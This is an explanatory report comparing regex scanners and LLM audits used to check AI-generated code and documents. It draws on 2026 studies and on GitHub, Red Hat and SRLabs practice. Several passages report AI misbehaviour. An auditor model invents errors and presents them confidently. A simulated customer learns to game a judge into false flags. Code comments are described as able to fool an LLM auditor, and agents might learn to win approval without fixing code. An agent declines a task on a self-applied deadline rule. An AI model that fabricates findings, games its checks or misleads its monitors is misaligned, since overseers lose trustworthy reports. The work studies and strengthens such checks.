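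Calibration may still help an organisation whose work is repetitive. The rules that Zhang and colleagues wrote from OpenClaw's older flaws caught many of its later ones. A program's new flaws probably resemble its old ones more than the flaws in one task resemble those in another. A firm that generates thousands of similar programs could therefore gain more from calibration than one whose tasks keep changing. Both kinds of firm should test the rules on tasks that were not used to write them.

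### What an agent does with a wrong or missing warning

A false alarm can damage working code if an agent tries to fix the supposed fault. Han and colleagues tested this on 15 tasks for which two models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, had always written secure code. They deliberately made the rules misfire. One rule flagged every use of a hashing library in a task that required one.

In one setup, the scanner checked each finished program, and the model had to rewrite any program that triggered a warning. Without false alarms, 5.3% of Qwen3.6's programs and none of Gemma 4's failed their functional tests. When the rules flagged code that the task required, these shares rose to 14.7% and 10.7%. In 75% of the cases the researchers examined, the models accepted the false warning.

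SecReason scans the code a model drafts during its reasoning and inserts the warning there. In this setup, false alarms raised the failure rate by at most 4 percentage points, and the models rejected the false warning outright in 45% of the runs examined. Each failure rate comes from only 75 runs, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain, but an early warning seems to give the model more opportunity to question it.

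Missing warnings limited the system more. On tasks where Qwen3.6 had previously written insecure code, SecReason with the standard rules raised the share of secure, working programs from 12.6% to 27.7%. With the calibrated rules, the share was 80.5%. Of the 222 insecure programs that Qwen3.6 still delivered under the standard rules, 180 never triggered a warning.

### Whether agents can write sound checkers

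Writing good rules takes expert time, so a team might want an agent to do it. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks based on published security flaws. In each task, the agent received the patch that fixed a flaw, the affected functions before and after the fix, and tools for running a checker. It had 50 minutes to write a checker for that kind of flaw. Seven models each ran in three harnesses.

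A hidden test rebuilt each checker and ran it on the vulnerable and repaired versions of the code. The checker had to flag the flaw in the vulnerable version but not in the repaired one. The checker then scanned more of the project so the researchers could look for false alarms. Claude Opus 5 judged a sample of the alerts from this wider scan, how well the checker captured the flaw, and how carefully the agent had worked.

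| Stage | Average share of all tasks |
|---|---|
| The checker compiled | 78.3% |
| It distinguished the vulnerable code from the repaired code | 73.7% |
| It passed every requirement | 32.3% |

The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenCode harness, passed 45.3% of the tasks.

A team that tests a new checker on one bad file and its repaired version is therefore likely to overestimate how well it works, much as testing two addresses did not reveal the differences between the three example.com checks.

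Not every failure means that the checker was unsound. In a sample of 4,360 failed runs, 25% ran out of time and 23% failed because of how the agent had worked. Another 21% modelled the flaw inadequately, and 16% raised too many false alarms. In some cases, the agent planned to trace the paths through a program but then wrote a simpler syntax check that ignored the conditions on each path. When He and colleagues dropped the requirements about working method and finishing normally, the pass rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode rose from 39.7% to 48.7%.

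Being able to run the checker appeared to help a great deal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 13.3% of the tasks when it could not see the results of compiling and scanning. Some other conditions also differed between the two experiments, so the missing feedback may not explain the whole drop.

A regex is much easier to write than these checkers, which worked on parsed code and often had to follow data through a program. But each task gave the agents an exact example of the fault and its repair, which policy authors rarely have. The 32.3% figure therefore does not estimate how often an agent would write a good regex for a sentence in a policy.

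### Patterns on generated prose

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used language models to draft hazard analyses, which describe how a machine could cause harm and how to prevent it. A regex scanner then searched each analysis for signs that it covered 29 principles, much like checking whether a letter contains a required disclosure.

The researchers wrote permissive patterns for 21 principles of good hazard analysis because they preferred false matches to missed ones. They wrote stricter patterns for the other 8 principles, which concerned AI tools and included logging every call to a model. One prohibits the tool from exporting a report before it has passed its checks. Its pattern required three kinds of word close together, so that an ordinary mention of reported failures wouldn't match.

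The researchers tested the strict patterns on 13 analyses of an automatic braking system that contained no language model. They report that six of the patterns matched nothing and the pattern about exports matched once. The false match was in a passage on lane markings that included the words "failures were reported" and "prior to release".

The test that produced one false match in 13 documents was easy, because an analysis of brakes has little reason to discuss model logs or report exports. Analyses by other models matched more often. When Gemini 2.5 Flash analysed the same braking system, two of the eight strict patterns matched in each of three runs. Claude Sonnet 4's analyses of a medical infusion pump matched 3.7 of the eight on average. Nobody labelled these matches as true or false, and some may have been correct, since a pump can keep an audit log.

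Longer analyses also tended to match more patterns. The researchers gave the tool three descriptions of itself that covered the same components in different amounts of detail. The resulting analyses listed 48, 60 and 80 possible unsafe actions and matched 3, 4 and 8 of the strict patterns. If a scanner only looks for required wording, a model that writes more may pass more often without following the rule any better.

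Recall is harder to judge because no safety experts labeled the documents. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns can miss paraphrases. They compared the scanner with GPT-4o, which read the analyses from five runs and decided which principles each covered. The two agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.39. Across the five runs, the strict patterns recorded 16 principles as present, while GPT-4o recorded 2. Either most of the strict matches were false or GPT-4o missed most of the real ones, and we can't tell which without human labels.

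The tool also uses fixed checks for claims an analysis should not make, such as that it is "complete" or "certification-ready". The paper doesn't give error rates for these checks. A simple search for "complete" would also flag "This analysis is not complete", which is the kind of disclaimer the tool's own principles require.

Patterns can be very accurate on prose when a rule is about form, such as Django's rule on past-tense commit messages. Neither the hazard-analysis study nor the SOC 2 study measures how often a scanner is wrong about a rule that depends on meaning, such as the ban on promising a customer a particular outcome.

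## How reliable LLM audits are

An LLM audit can recognise a promise without a list of words, but it is useful only if most of its verdicts are right. In tests published in 2026, one model flagged most of its inputs and another passed almost everything.

### A judge that flagged three-quarters of its cases

In *PROBE* (October 2026), Mishra, Sharma and colleagues built a simulated airline-booking assistant with 20 rules and had another language model play its customers. Programs checked 16 of the rules, and an LLM judge, which the paper doesn't name, checked the other four. For each case, the judge received one rule, part of the conversation and a record of the tools the assistant had used, then decided whether the assistant had broken the rule.

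Two of the researchers independently labelled 208 cases and disagreed on one. The table compares the judge's verdicts with theirs on the other 207.

| | Humans: violation | Humans: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge flagged 159 cases, or 77%, whereas the humans found violations in only 42, or 20%.

precision = 38 ÷ (38 + 121) = 24%

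recall = 38 ÷ (38 + 4) = 90%

The judge caught nearly all the violations, but about three in four of its flags were false. It wrongly flagged 121 of the 165 compliant cases, a false-positive rate of 73%. If only 5% of the cases had been violations, about 6% of its flags would have been correct at the same error rates.

| Rule | Severity | Precision of the judge's flags |
|---|---|---|
| Get explicit confirmation before changing anything | Critical | 0% |
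| Suggest a return flight when one is plausible | Low | 12% |
| Never reveal internal pricing codes | High | 18% |
| Mention premium options when they are available | Low | 65% |

The judge did worst on the confirmation rule, the most serious of the four. The assistant mostly searched for flights and rarely held or booked one, so it had few chances to break this rule. A program that looked for changes made without confirmation found none, so the judge must have flagged conversations in which the assistant had followed the rule or had nothing to confirm.

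Mishra and colleagues then rescored their results without the judge. For three of the four rules, they used regexes and checks against the booking data, though they acknowledge that these methods may miss violations that depend on meaning.

### A model that passed almost everything

*AIRA*, a paper from April 2026, reports the opposite problem. Its scanner looks for code that hides its own failures, such as a function that fails to save a record but still returns "ok". *AIRA* applies both this scanner and a language model, minimax-m2:cloud, to the same code.

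| Code checked | Scanner's findings | Model's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole repository (1,124 files) | 3,297 | 0 |
| Runtime component (28 files) | 222 | 5 |
| Programming interface (58 files) | 250 | 6 |
| `critic_infrastructure.py` | 34 | 6 |
| `deliberation.py` | 26 | 0 |
| `startup.py` | 29 | 0 |

These figures don't prove that the model was wrong, because nobody independently reviewed the scanner's findings, and some of the 222 in the runtime component may be false alarms. According to the paper, not every flagged pattern is a defect. A program may deliberately carry on after a minor error, for example when it can't load a profile picture. A model that passes such code is right, but the comparison counts this as a miss.

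The prompt was also too long and lost part of its text, so the model didn't receive the whole repository. Its score of zero there is weak evidence of how well it judges code it has read.

Counting findings can also exaggerate how much the scanner and the model disagree. In `critic_infrastructure.py`, the scanner reported 34 findings and the model reported 6. But the scanner's findings came from 7 failed checks, and the model also failed the file on 5 of those checks.

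The results for the other two single files are harder to explain, because the model received both files in full and still passed all 15 checks that the scanner had marked as failed. Some of those 15 verdicts are probably wrong, but only a human review could show how many.

*AIRA* suggests that training on human approval teaches models to hide failures in the code they write and to overlook failures in the code they review. But the judge in the airline study was too strict, so not all LLM audits are lenient, and a team can't assume it knows which way its own audit will err.

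### Invented findings in large batches

In *When Auditors Fabricate* (September 2026), Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues planted errors in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. Each paper had one misspelling, one reversed claim (such as "fragile" in place of "robust") and one absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). The study scored 60 papers, with 180 planted errors in total.

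| Papers | How the model received them | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One at a time | 3 of 6 |
| 10 | One batch of 7 and one of 3 | 18 of 30 |
| 48 | Six batches of 8 | 4 of 144 |

In tests with 1 to 10 documents, the model missed 15 of the 36 errors, though Parekh and colleagues call detection at this scale "serviceable". It found 9 of the 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of the 12 misspellings and 6 of the 12 reversed claims. A spell-checker would probably have caught more of the misspellings, which included "knowlege" and "buisness".

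When given 48 papers, the model returned complete tables with page numbers and reasons and reported no difficulty, but many of the errors it listed did not exist. For example, it listed a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", neither of which appeared in any paper. These inventions resemble the planted absurdities, so a reader could only have recognised them as false by opening the papers.

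Batch size is unlikely to explain the failures, because the failed batches had only one more paper than the successful one. The model found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of 7 papers and at most 2 of 24 in each batch of 8.

A more likely explanation is that the model couldn't read some of the papers. It had to fetch each one from a web address, and if fetches began to fail, it may have guessed the contents of papers it never received. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from overload. They propose testing it by comparing documents fetched by address with documents pasted into the prompt, keeping the batch size fixed. They ran each test only once, on a free version of the model.

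### When LLMs find more than rule-based scanners

Other studies compared LLMs and rule-based scanners on the same code. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) used 26 small Python applications that their developers had deliberately made insecure, mostly for teaching. The researchers hand-labelled 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps that look dangerous but are safe. Each general-purpose model could search the files and run commands before reporting its findings.

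| Tool (March 2026) | Precision | Recall | Applications finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 38.8% | 80.9% | 26 of 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 49.8% | 23 of 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 49.1% | 24 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0% | 45.6% | 19 of 26 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 92.7% | 26.3% | 24 of 26 |
| Semgrep | 20.5% | 17.5% | 25 of 26 |
| Snyk Code | 28.2% | 16.7% | 25 of 26 |
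| SonarQube | 61.1% | 6.5% | 26 of 26 |

The last three tools are rule-based, and all ten general-purpose models in the study had higher recall than any of them. The gap was especially wide for SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker run database commands through a program's input. The general-purpose models found 95% of these flaws, while the rule-based tools found 32%.

Pellew and Raza sell Kolega.Dev, an LLM-based scanner, and they wrote the labels and chose the ranking formula. Their formula weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, which puts Kolega.Dev first, but Sonnet 4.6 comes first when the two are weighted equally. The rule-based tools score well below the best general-purpose models under both formulas. Anyone can rescore the published results.

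The size of the gap may differ for other code. The applications are public, so their flaws may have been in the models' training data. The rule-based tools ran with default settings. A finding counted as false unless it matched a labelled flaw by file, type and approximate line, so reporting a real flaw missing from the labels would have lowered a tool's precision. Most working programs contain far fewer flaws, which would probably lower every tool's precision.

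The models were also less dependable than the rule-based tools. Opus 4.6 produced no usable result for 7 of the 26 applications, and the scoring treats those as though it had found nothing. Scanning 100,000 lines cost about $83 with Sonnet 4.6 and about $11 with Kimi K2.5, which found 45.0% of the flaws.

GitHub's SecLab Taskflow Agent, running on GPT-5.4, found only 7.7% of the flaws even though it was built for security, because it checked for only three to five kinds of threat in each application.

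### When local models find less

In a June 2026 study, a rule-based scanner appeared to clearly outperform LLMs. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (Yohn, Flancher and colleagues) compared gemma3, llama3.1 and qwen2.5, all run on a gaming laptop, with Bandit, which checks the syntax tree of Python code. Each model read 224 files from three open-source projects, one file at a time.

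Bandit reported 41 issues of medium or high severity, 37 in Fail2ban and four in another project. Measured against these issues, the highest recall of any model was 3% in Fail2ban and 25% in the other project.

However, Bandit's own findings served as the ground truth, so its recall was 100% by definition, and its false alarms counted against any model that correctly ignored them. Finding a real flaw that Bandit had missed didn't improve a model's recall. The researchers mention several possible such finds, including a path traversal that qwen2.5 reported, but didn't confirm them.

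The models' false alarms are better evidence against them, because people reviewed the code. One model flagged `calendar.MONDAY`, a standard constant for a day of the week, as a hard-coded secret. False-positive rates range from 14% to 89% in the results table, depending on the model and project, but from 49% to 90% in the paper's discussion. The models also often gave a file name or line number that didn't exist, so a programmer would have to search for the supposed fault.

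The models were also slow. Yohn and colleagues estimate that each one needed one to four hours per project, while Bandit took less than a minute. A check that slow is of little use before every commit, though it could run overnight.

These results don't contradict the RealVuln results, because the LLMs worked under very different conditions. Sonnet 4.6 could follow a value from one file to another, whereas the local models were much weaker and were given only one file at a time. The studies suggest that a team can't replace a strong model with a small local one and expect similar results.

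### Why to compare a check with flagging everything

A check's score can look respectable even when the check adds little. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, tested audits of the tools that AI agents have permission to use. For each agent, the audit had to identify the tools that its task didn't require. The August 2026 paper compares a language model with a scanner that matches words, using a score called F1:

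F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The model scored 0.695 and the scanner 0.648 on the 1,182 agent configurations that both evaluated. The difference is small but probably not due to chance (95% interval 0.021 to 0.074).

A rule that flagged every tool as unnecessary scored 0.601. Its recall was 100%, and its precision equalled the share of tools that were unnecessary. If v is that share, the score is 2v ÷ (1 + v), so about 43% of the tools were unnecessary. The scanner scored only about 0.05 higher than this rule, and the model scored about 0.09 higher.

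The same comparison can be made for other checks whose results include both kinds of error.

| Check | Share of violations | F1 for flagging everything | F1 for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in the airline study | 20% | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Scanner in CatchBench | 43% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Model in CatchBench | 43% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| LLM checks in TellOnce | 50% | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The airline judge caught 90% of violations but was barely better than flagging everything. TellOnce's LLM checks did much better, but that test had only 48 artefacts.

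The comparison can also make a low score look better. The invented scanner that caught 30 of 50 violations among 1,000 artefacts has an F1 of only 0.47, but flagging all 1,000 would score less than 0.10. The scanner therefore saves reviewers a lot of reading.

CatchBench also shows why it is worth checking how researchers made their labels. Two language models labeled 661 of its 1,187 configurations. Zhao and colleagues used a third model as the auditor, because either of the first two would have been scored against labels it had helped produce. In another group of configurations, the one tool the task needed always came first in the list, so a rule that kept the first tool and flagged the others got a perfect score without using the tools' names.

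Newer models don't remove the need for such checks. In another CatchBench test, models had to find the step where an agent's task went wrong, and their answers were compared with human labels. GPT-5.5 identified the right step in 45% of 126 failed runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored 45% to 50% over repeated runs. Choosing a step at random would have been right about 12% of the time.

### Narrow questions and small batches

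People often recommend asking an LLM about one rule at a time, but the evidence for this is mixed. The airline judge had one rule and a yes/no question, yet most of its flags were false. TellOnce also checked one rule at a time and got 45 of 48 verdicts right, but it gave its model written criteria for what counted as a violation. In CatchBench, breaking up the search for the faulty step rarely helped.

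A narrow question is still easier to test, because a reviewer can count the errors for each rule. Mishra and colleagues did this and found a precision of 0% for the confirmation rule and 65% for the rule on premium options. An average over both rules would have hidden the difference.

A program could avoid many bad questions by checking whether a rule applies before asking the model about it. For example, it can detect whether the assistant booked, changed or cancelled a flight, and ask about confirmation only if it did. This would probably have prevented most of the false flags for that rule. It would also reduce the number of model calls. Asking about 20 rules separately for 1,000 artefacts takes 20,000 calls.

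If each audit question covers only one rule, the team has to make sure that every rule in its policy has a question. The SecLab agent, which examined only a few threats in depth, missed more than 90% of the flaws.

The fall from 18 of 30 errors to 4 of 144 is weaker evidence for small batches than it appears, because the batches were nearly the same size. Small batches are still sensible because they make it easier to notice when a model returns nothing for a document. Putting the text in the prompt and confirming that all of it arrived is more important. This would have exposed the shortened prompt in *AIRA* and ruled out failed fetches in the test with planted errors.

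### Quotations and repeated runs

An audit can require the model to quote the text behind each finding. A program then searches the artefact for the quotation and rejects the finding if the quotation is missing. Parekh and colleagues recommend this check, which would have rejected the squirrel and the toaster. It would also catch many of the invented code locations in the comparison with Bandit.

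A genuine quotation doesn't make the finding correct. The airline judge could have quoted a real sentence from the conversation and still misapplied the rule. Checking quotations also doesn't catch violations the model missed. If a letter lacks a required disclosure, the model has nothing to quote, so the program would need to accept findings about missing text in another form.

Repeated runs help with errors that vary from one run to the next. Suppose a model judges an artefact correctly 80% of the time, and its errors in separate runs are independent. The chance that at least two of three runs are right is:

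0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Repeating an LLM audit can show that a verdict is unstable, but it won't expose an error if the model misreads the rule the same way every time. Repeated runs of the airline judge agreed on more than 90% of labels, even though the judge's labels matched the human labels only 40% of the time.

### Calibration against human labels

The strongest recommendation from these studies is to compare the model's judgments with people's before relying on it. Mishra and colleagues needed only about 200 labelled cases to find that their judge was unfit for use. The sample has to include artefacts that the model passed. If violations are rare, a team can plant some, as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did.

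For estimating recall, the number of violations in a sample matters more than the sample's total size. The airline sample had 42 violations, so the 95% interval for the judge's 90% recall runs from 78% to 96%. With 10 violations, the estimate would be much less certain.

Once a team knows both error rates, it can estimate how many violations a new batch contains:

share of violations = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

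If the airline judge flags 77% of the cases in a batch, the estimated violation rate, given the judge's recall and false-positive rate, is about 21%. If it flags 80%, the estimate rises to 39%. A three-point increase in the share of cases flagged almost doubles the estimate because the judge flags compliant cases nearly as often as violations. A judge with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would give a much steadier estimate.

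The labels also need renewing, because the error rates may change when the provider updates the model, somebody rewrites the prompt, or the artefacts change.

### When the audited text influences the auditor

False claims in the text under review can mislead an LLM audit but not a regex scanner. Suppose a generated file contains the comment `# The address is masked before logging`, but the code logs the address in full. A regex that looks for the log call gives the same verdict with or without the comment, but an LLM might treat the comment as true.

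The airline study offers indirect evidence of this problem. Mishra and colleagues trained the model that played the customer by rewarding it when the assistant appeared to break a rule, and the judge's verdicts counted towards the reward. With one training method, the judge's flags for the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a program confirmed none of them. The customer model never saw the judge's instructions, yet it seems to have learned to steer conversations in ways that triggered false flags. Flags didn't rise like this with another training method.

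In that case the reward encouraged false alarms. A coding agent that has to pass an LLM audit is instead rewarded for avoiding alarms, so it might learn to write comments that win approval without fixing the code. None of these studies tested that directly.

A team can limit some kinds of influence by withholding information from the model, as the SOC 2 study did with the scorer's verdict. Comments are harder to withhold because they may contain facts the auditor needs. A team could test for their influence by adding false reassurances to files with known violations and running the audit again. If the verdicts change, the audit is relying on claims in the files about their own compliance.

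## What happened where scanners and LLM audits were used in real work

Most of the error rates so far come from tests that researchers designed to measure them. Records from everyday work are messier, because people fix problems as they go and rarely learn what they missed. The fullest record covers the private repository that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi both ran and studied. Three companies have also described how they combine language models with scanners or human reviewers, each reporting on its own product or service.

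### Six weeks and 118 failures

The study ran from 4 September to 15 October 2026, a period with 912 commits. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had a policy of logging every agent failure that could happen again, along with its fix. A search of the logs and commit history, with help from language models, produced a list of 118 failures.

The largest group, with 48 failures, was stale documentation, meaning statements that were true until something else in the repository changed. Only 4 failures counted as rule violations, although destructive commands and privacy risks had their own categories. These counts partly reflect where people looked, since two LLM audits of the whole repository on 14 October found 35 of the 48 stale-documentation failures. Excluding that day, stale documentation accounts for 13 of 83 failures.

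Fifty-seven fixes only corrected the affected document or record. Another 38 added or changed code, such as a hook or a commit check, and 23 added or changed a written rule. The same kind of failure recurred after 39 of the fixes and did not recur for at least a week after 8 others. The outcome of the remaining 71 is unclear from the records, mostly because the fix was less than a week old when the study ended.

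### What the command guard caught and missed

Because the guard searched the raw text of each command, it blocked a harmless documentation edit that only quoted a forbidden command in a commit message or search string. It made the same mistake again weeks later. An invented command shows how this can happen:

`git commit -m "Explain why nobody may run git reset --hard"`

Running `git reset --hard` throws away uncommitted work, but here the words are only part of a message, like the comment that `log.*email` flags.

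The guard also missed a real variant of the command. Its pattern required `reset` directly after `git`, but Git accepts some options in between, so the guard didn't block `git -C notes reset --hard`. Widening the pattern to `git.*reset --hard` would catch this variant but also block `git log --grep "reset --hard"`, which only searches old commit messages. A program that first split each command into its parts could distinguish the two.

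In 74 recorded Claude Code sessions, the guard blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions, which remove a folder and everything in it. It also blocked all four forced pushes, which can overwrite the history on a server. Neither figure measures recall, the share of dangerous commands that the guard blocks. The transcripts contained personal data, so Hassanzadeh Aliabadi extracted only counts, which don't show which deletions were dangerous. Four forced pushes are also a very small sample. A guard that blocked only 70% of forced pushes would still block all four about a quarter of the time.

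On 24 September an agent removed a personal identifier from a file, then wrote the same identifier into the change-log entry that described the removal. The leak got through because the secret scanner didn't check the change log.

### Replaying old failures with and without the fix

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures to find out whether their fixes still mattered. For each failure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the task three times in a copy of the repository from just before the fix, and three times in a copy with only that fix added.

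The clearest result came from a commit check on the number of skills (files of instructions for particular tasks) in a repository. Several documents stated this number, so an agent that added a skill had to update each of them. Without the check, the agent left one or two numbers wrong in all three runs. With the check in place, the agent attempted the task in two of three runs. In both, the check rejected the first commit and printed the faulty lines and the true number, and the agent corrected them. In the third run, the agent declined the task because another rule required it to put off non-essential jobs when a deadline was near.

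The difference between three failures in three runs and none in two could easily be chance (p = 0.10). A better reason to trust the check is that it counted the files on disk and compared the count with the text, which required no interpretation.

A second commit check banned em dashes from job-application letters, an ideal rule for a regex because it concerns a single character. Sonnet 5.5 wrote no em dashes in six letters, with or without the check. The older Sonnet 5 wrote one while the check was active, and the agent removed it after the check rejected the commit. A prose rule about estimating how long tasks would take was less effective. Sonnet 4.5 overestimated by a factor of two or more in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it.

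The replay provides little evidence about the command guard. The original failure was a `git reset --hard` that wiped out unsaved notes, but none of the six new runs tried that command. The agent saved the notes to a separate file first. A newer model may no longer make the mistake, or the reconstructed task may have lacked whatever caused it. All 30 sessions took about ten minutes and cost $3.55, so a team could afford to repeat such a test whenever it changes models.

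### New checks, new kinds of stale documentation

Each check on the documentation dealt with one kind of stale statement, and another kind turned up within one to nine days.

| Date | What the new check covered | What came to light next |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Files that must change together | Wrong counts of skills and scripts |
| 3 October | Those counts | Names of scripts that no longer existed |
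| 9 October | Those names | 38 other stale statements |

The two LLM audits of 14 October found the 38 statements in the last row, but many of them may already have been stale for weeks. The sequence still shows that the checks lagged behind the repository, because somebody had to notice a kind of error before writing a check for it.

A limit on the size of AGENTS.md had a different side effect. On 18 September, the day the limit took effect, the file shrank from 3,543 words to 1,927. But the rules mostly moved to other files, and the total rule text peaked at 17,366 words four days later. The check shortened the file that every agent reads at the start, but didn't limit how many rules the agents had to follow.

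### How much the monthly audit found

The test of the monthly audit used a copy of the repository from 14 October, just before the owner corrected a batch of stale statements. The answer key consisted of 47 of those statements and the 20 planted errors. Three models each ran the audit three times.

| Model | Known stale statements found per run | Average share | Average share of planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
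| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 to 18 of 47 | 26% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 to 25 of 47 | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 to 21 of 47 | 41% | 83% |

Opus handed the reading of files to Haiku helpers, which may be why it found fewer of the real stale statements than Sonnet did.

The nine runs raised eight false alarms in total. At least 93% of the findings in each run were correct, compared with only 24% of the airline judge's flags. The task probably made high precision easier, because the repository contained many stale statements and a model could often confirm one by opening another file. The runs also found nine stale statements that were missing from the answer key.

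Together, the three Sonnet runs of the audit found 30 of the 47 known stale statements (64%). If their errors had been independent, they should have found about 87%. All nine runs missed the same 12 statements.

Detection of the planted errors depended heavily on their kind.

| Planted error | Times found in nine runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong time for a scheduled job | 27 of 27 |
| Old name for something renamed | 25 of 27 |
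| Path to a file that doesn't exist | 43 of 54 |
| Changed wording of a rule | 7 of 9 |
| Wrong count of items | 26 of 36 |
| Wrong description of what a script does | 6 of 18 |
| Outdated deadline | 3 of 9 |

These results cast some doubt on leaving questions of meaning to the language model. The audit did best on errors that another file or a folder listing plainly contradicted, and a program could catch several of these, such as a missing file, every time. It did much worse on descriptions of what a script does, which a program can't easily check against the script. But only two planted errors were of that kind and only one was a deadline, so the low rates could be largely due to those particular examples.

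The order of the checks may explain some of the gap between planted and real errors. The real stale statements had survived the commit checks, while the planted ones never went through a commit. An audit that runs after mechanical checks is left with the errors those checks missed, which may be harder to find.

Because the audit ran last, a stale statement could also mislead agents for up to a month. The audit only reported its findings, though, so its eight false alarms didn't block any work.

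The 50% figure is probably too high. An earlier LLM audit had found 22 of the 47 statements in the answer key, so the key favours errors that a model can detect. Another 11 statements in the key were borderline cases. One person designed the system, wrote most of the fixes, chose the tests and approved the answer key, and Opus 5.5 did the first scoring. A company with hundreds of developers might get quite different results.

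### Red Hat puts the scanner first

Red Hat's security scanners check source code for possible flaws, and more than 80% of their findings can be false alarms. Red Hat and NVIDIA developed a system called SastAI that uses a language model to investigate each finding in context and decide whether it is real.

In 2026 Red Hat and IBM Research added a way for SastAI to learn from past decisions. They had about 8,000 findings from more than 200 software packages, each with a human verdict and justification. A strong model turned the justifications into a library of recurring patterns, such as typical reasons why a certain kind of warning is false. These patterns are descriptions for a model to read, not regular expressions. When SastAI examines a new finding, it receives only the descriptions that fit that kind of flaw.

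Red Hat put all of a package's findings in either the learning data or the test data. This was sensible, because the calibrated Semgrep rules did so badly on tasks they hadn't been written from. Red Hat reports an average gain of about 10% over SastAI without the library, "in common metrics" that it doesn't name. That figure measures how much the library helps, not how good the triage is overall. Since about 80% of the findings are false, a system that dismissed them all would be right about 80% of the time.

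The model can't recover anything the scanner missed, and it will remove some real flaws along with the false alarms. Suppose it removes 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the real flaws. These rates are invented, since Red Hat publishes neither.

| | Real flaws | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the scanner | 1,600 | 6,400 | 20% |
| After triage | 1,520 | 640 | 70% |

The developers would have to read 2,160 findings instead of 8,000. Whether that reduction justifies missing 80 flaws depends on how serious those flaws are and whether anyone would have read all 8,000 findings.

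### SRLabs puts people first

Security Research Labs, a German company that audits code for clients, uses the opposite order. According to its *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025), AI tools help auditors find their way around a project, but people start the search for flaws. A model scans the code for anything they overlooked only after they have finished.

About 80% of the model's findings were false positives. According to SRLabs, the rest included a handful of real issues, some severe, that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But every AI tool the company tried missed most of the critical flaws its auditors had found. The tools had particular trouble with flaws that spanned several files, such as when one part of a program depends on a condition that another part violates.

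Auditing the code before reading the model's suggestions protected the clients from those misses. If SRLabs had let the model choose which code its auditors examined, they might never have found most of the critical flaws. The auditors had also formed their own view of the code by the time they read the suggestions, many of which sounded plausible but were wrong. The drawback was that they had to review every suggestion by hand after the rest of the audit was complete.

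SRLabs' 80% and Red Hat's 80% do not show that models and scanners are equally noisy. The model at SRLabs searched code that experts had just examined, so there may have been few real flaws left to find. SRLabs also gives no totals, and its figures describe the models of early 2025. SRLabs forecast that a well-tuned model might replace a junior auditor for some standard tasks by 2026.

### GitHub moves from two separate checks to a sequence

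GitHub's secret scanning looks for passwords, access tokens and other credentials that developers have left in code. Many tokens have a fixed prefix and length, so they are easy to describe in a regex, but a database password can be almost any string. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* explains that regexes for such passwords raised too many false alarms, so the company tried a language model.

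The first version used GPT-3.5-Turbo. It did reasonably well on GitHub's own test cases but failed "spectacularly" in some customers' repositories, which contained unfamiliar kinds of files. Asking the model the same question several times made its answers more consistent but hardly more precise. Using the larger GPT-4 to confirm each candidate improved precision without lowering recall, but took more computing power.

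At that time GitHub used both regexes and a model to find leaked secrets. GitHub's *Secret scanning detects generic passwords with AI (public beta)* (2024) states that passwords found by the model appeared in a separate list of alerts and were excluded from push protection, which can block code before it enters a repository's history. A leaked token in a known format could therefore stop a push, but a leaked password could only raise an alert afterwards.

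In October 2026 GitHub put a regex scanner and a language model in sequence to detect credentials in code. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (2026), regular expressions first collect every string that looks like a credential. ModernBERT, a small language model that GitHub trained for this task, then scores each candidate based on the file's path, variable names and surrounding text. If the score is high enough, GitHub raises an alert or blocks the push.

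This means the regexes no longer have to tell a password from a build number, so GitHub can use patterns that match too much. Batu Ozturkler and Shengyu Fu of GitHub point out that adding exceptions to the patterns instead would risk hiding a real secret each time. As at Red Hat, the weakness is that a password no pattern matches never reaches the model.

Speed mattered as much as accuracy because the new model runs while a developer waits for a push. It assesses a batch of candidates in under two milliseconds, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026). GitHub says the model could more than double the number of secrets it stops in advance. Before the change, push protection blocked about 30% of newly detected secrets, and the other 70% were found only after exposure. Canceling an exposed credential by hand takes about 40 days on average.

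### What GitHub's figures measure

GitHub has published several impressive percentages, but none of them is a plain precision or recall.

In *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, GitHub reports that an extra verification step removed 75.76% of alerts that customers had confirmed as false. The test sample contained no real secrets, so the result doesn't show how many real secrets the step would wrongly reject, and a model that rejected every alert would have scored 100%.

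GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* reports a 95% reduction in false positives on a test set, with recall kept above a minimum GitHub had set beforehand. This is a better test because it accounts for missed secrets, but GitHub doesn't say what the minimum was.

Help Net Security reports that the October system had 13% higher precision and 19% higher recall than GitHub's earlier LLM system on the same public code. It doesn't give the starting values, so the new precision could be 60% or 95%. Median scanning time after a push fell by 86%, and the cost of running the model fell by more than 98%. These savings suggest that a small model trained for one question can replace a general one, at least for a company with as many labelled examples as GitHub.

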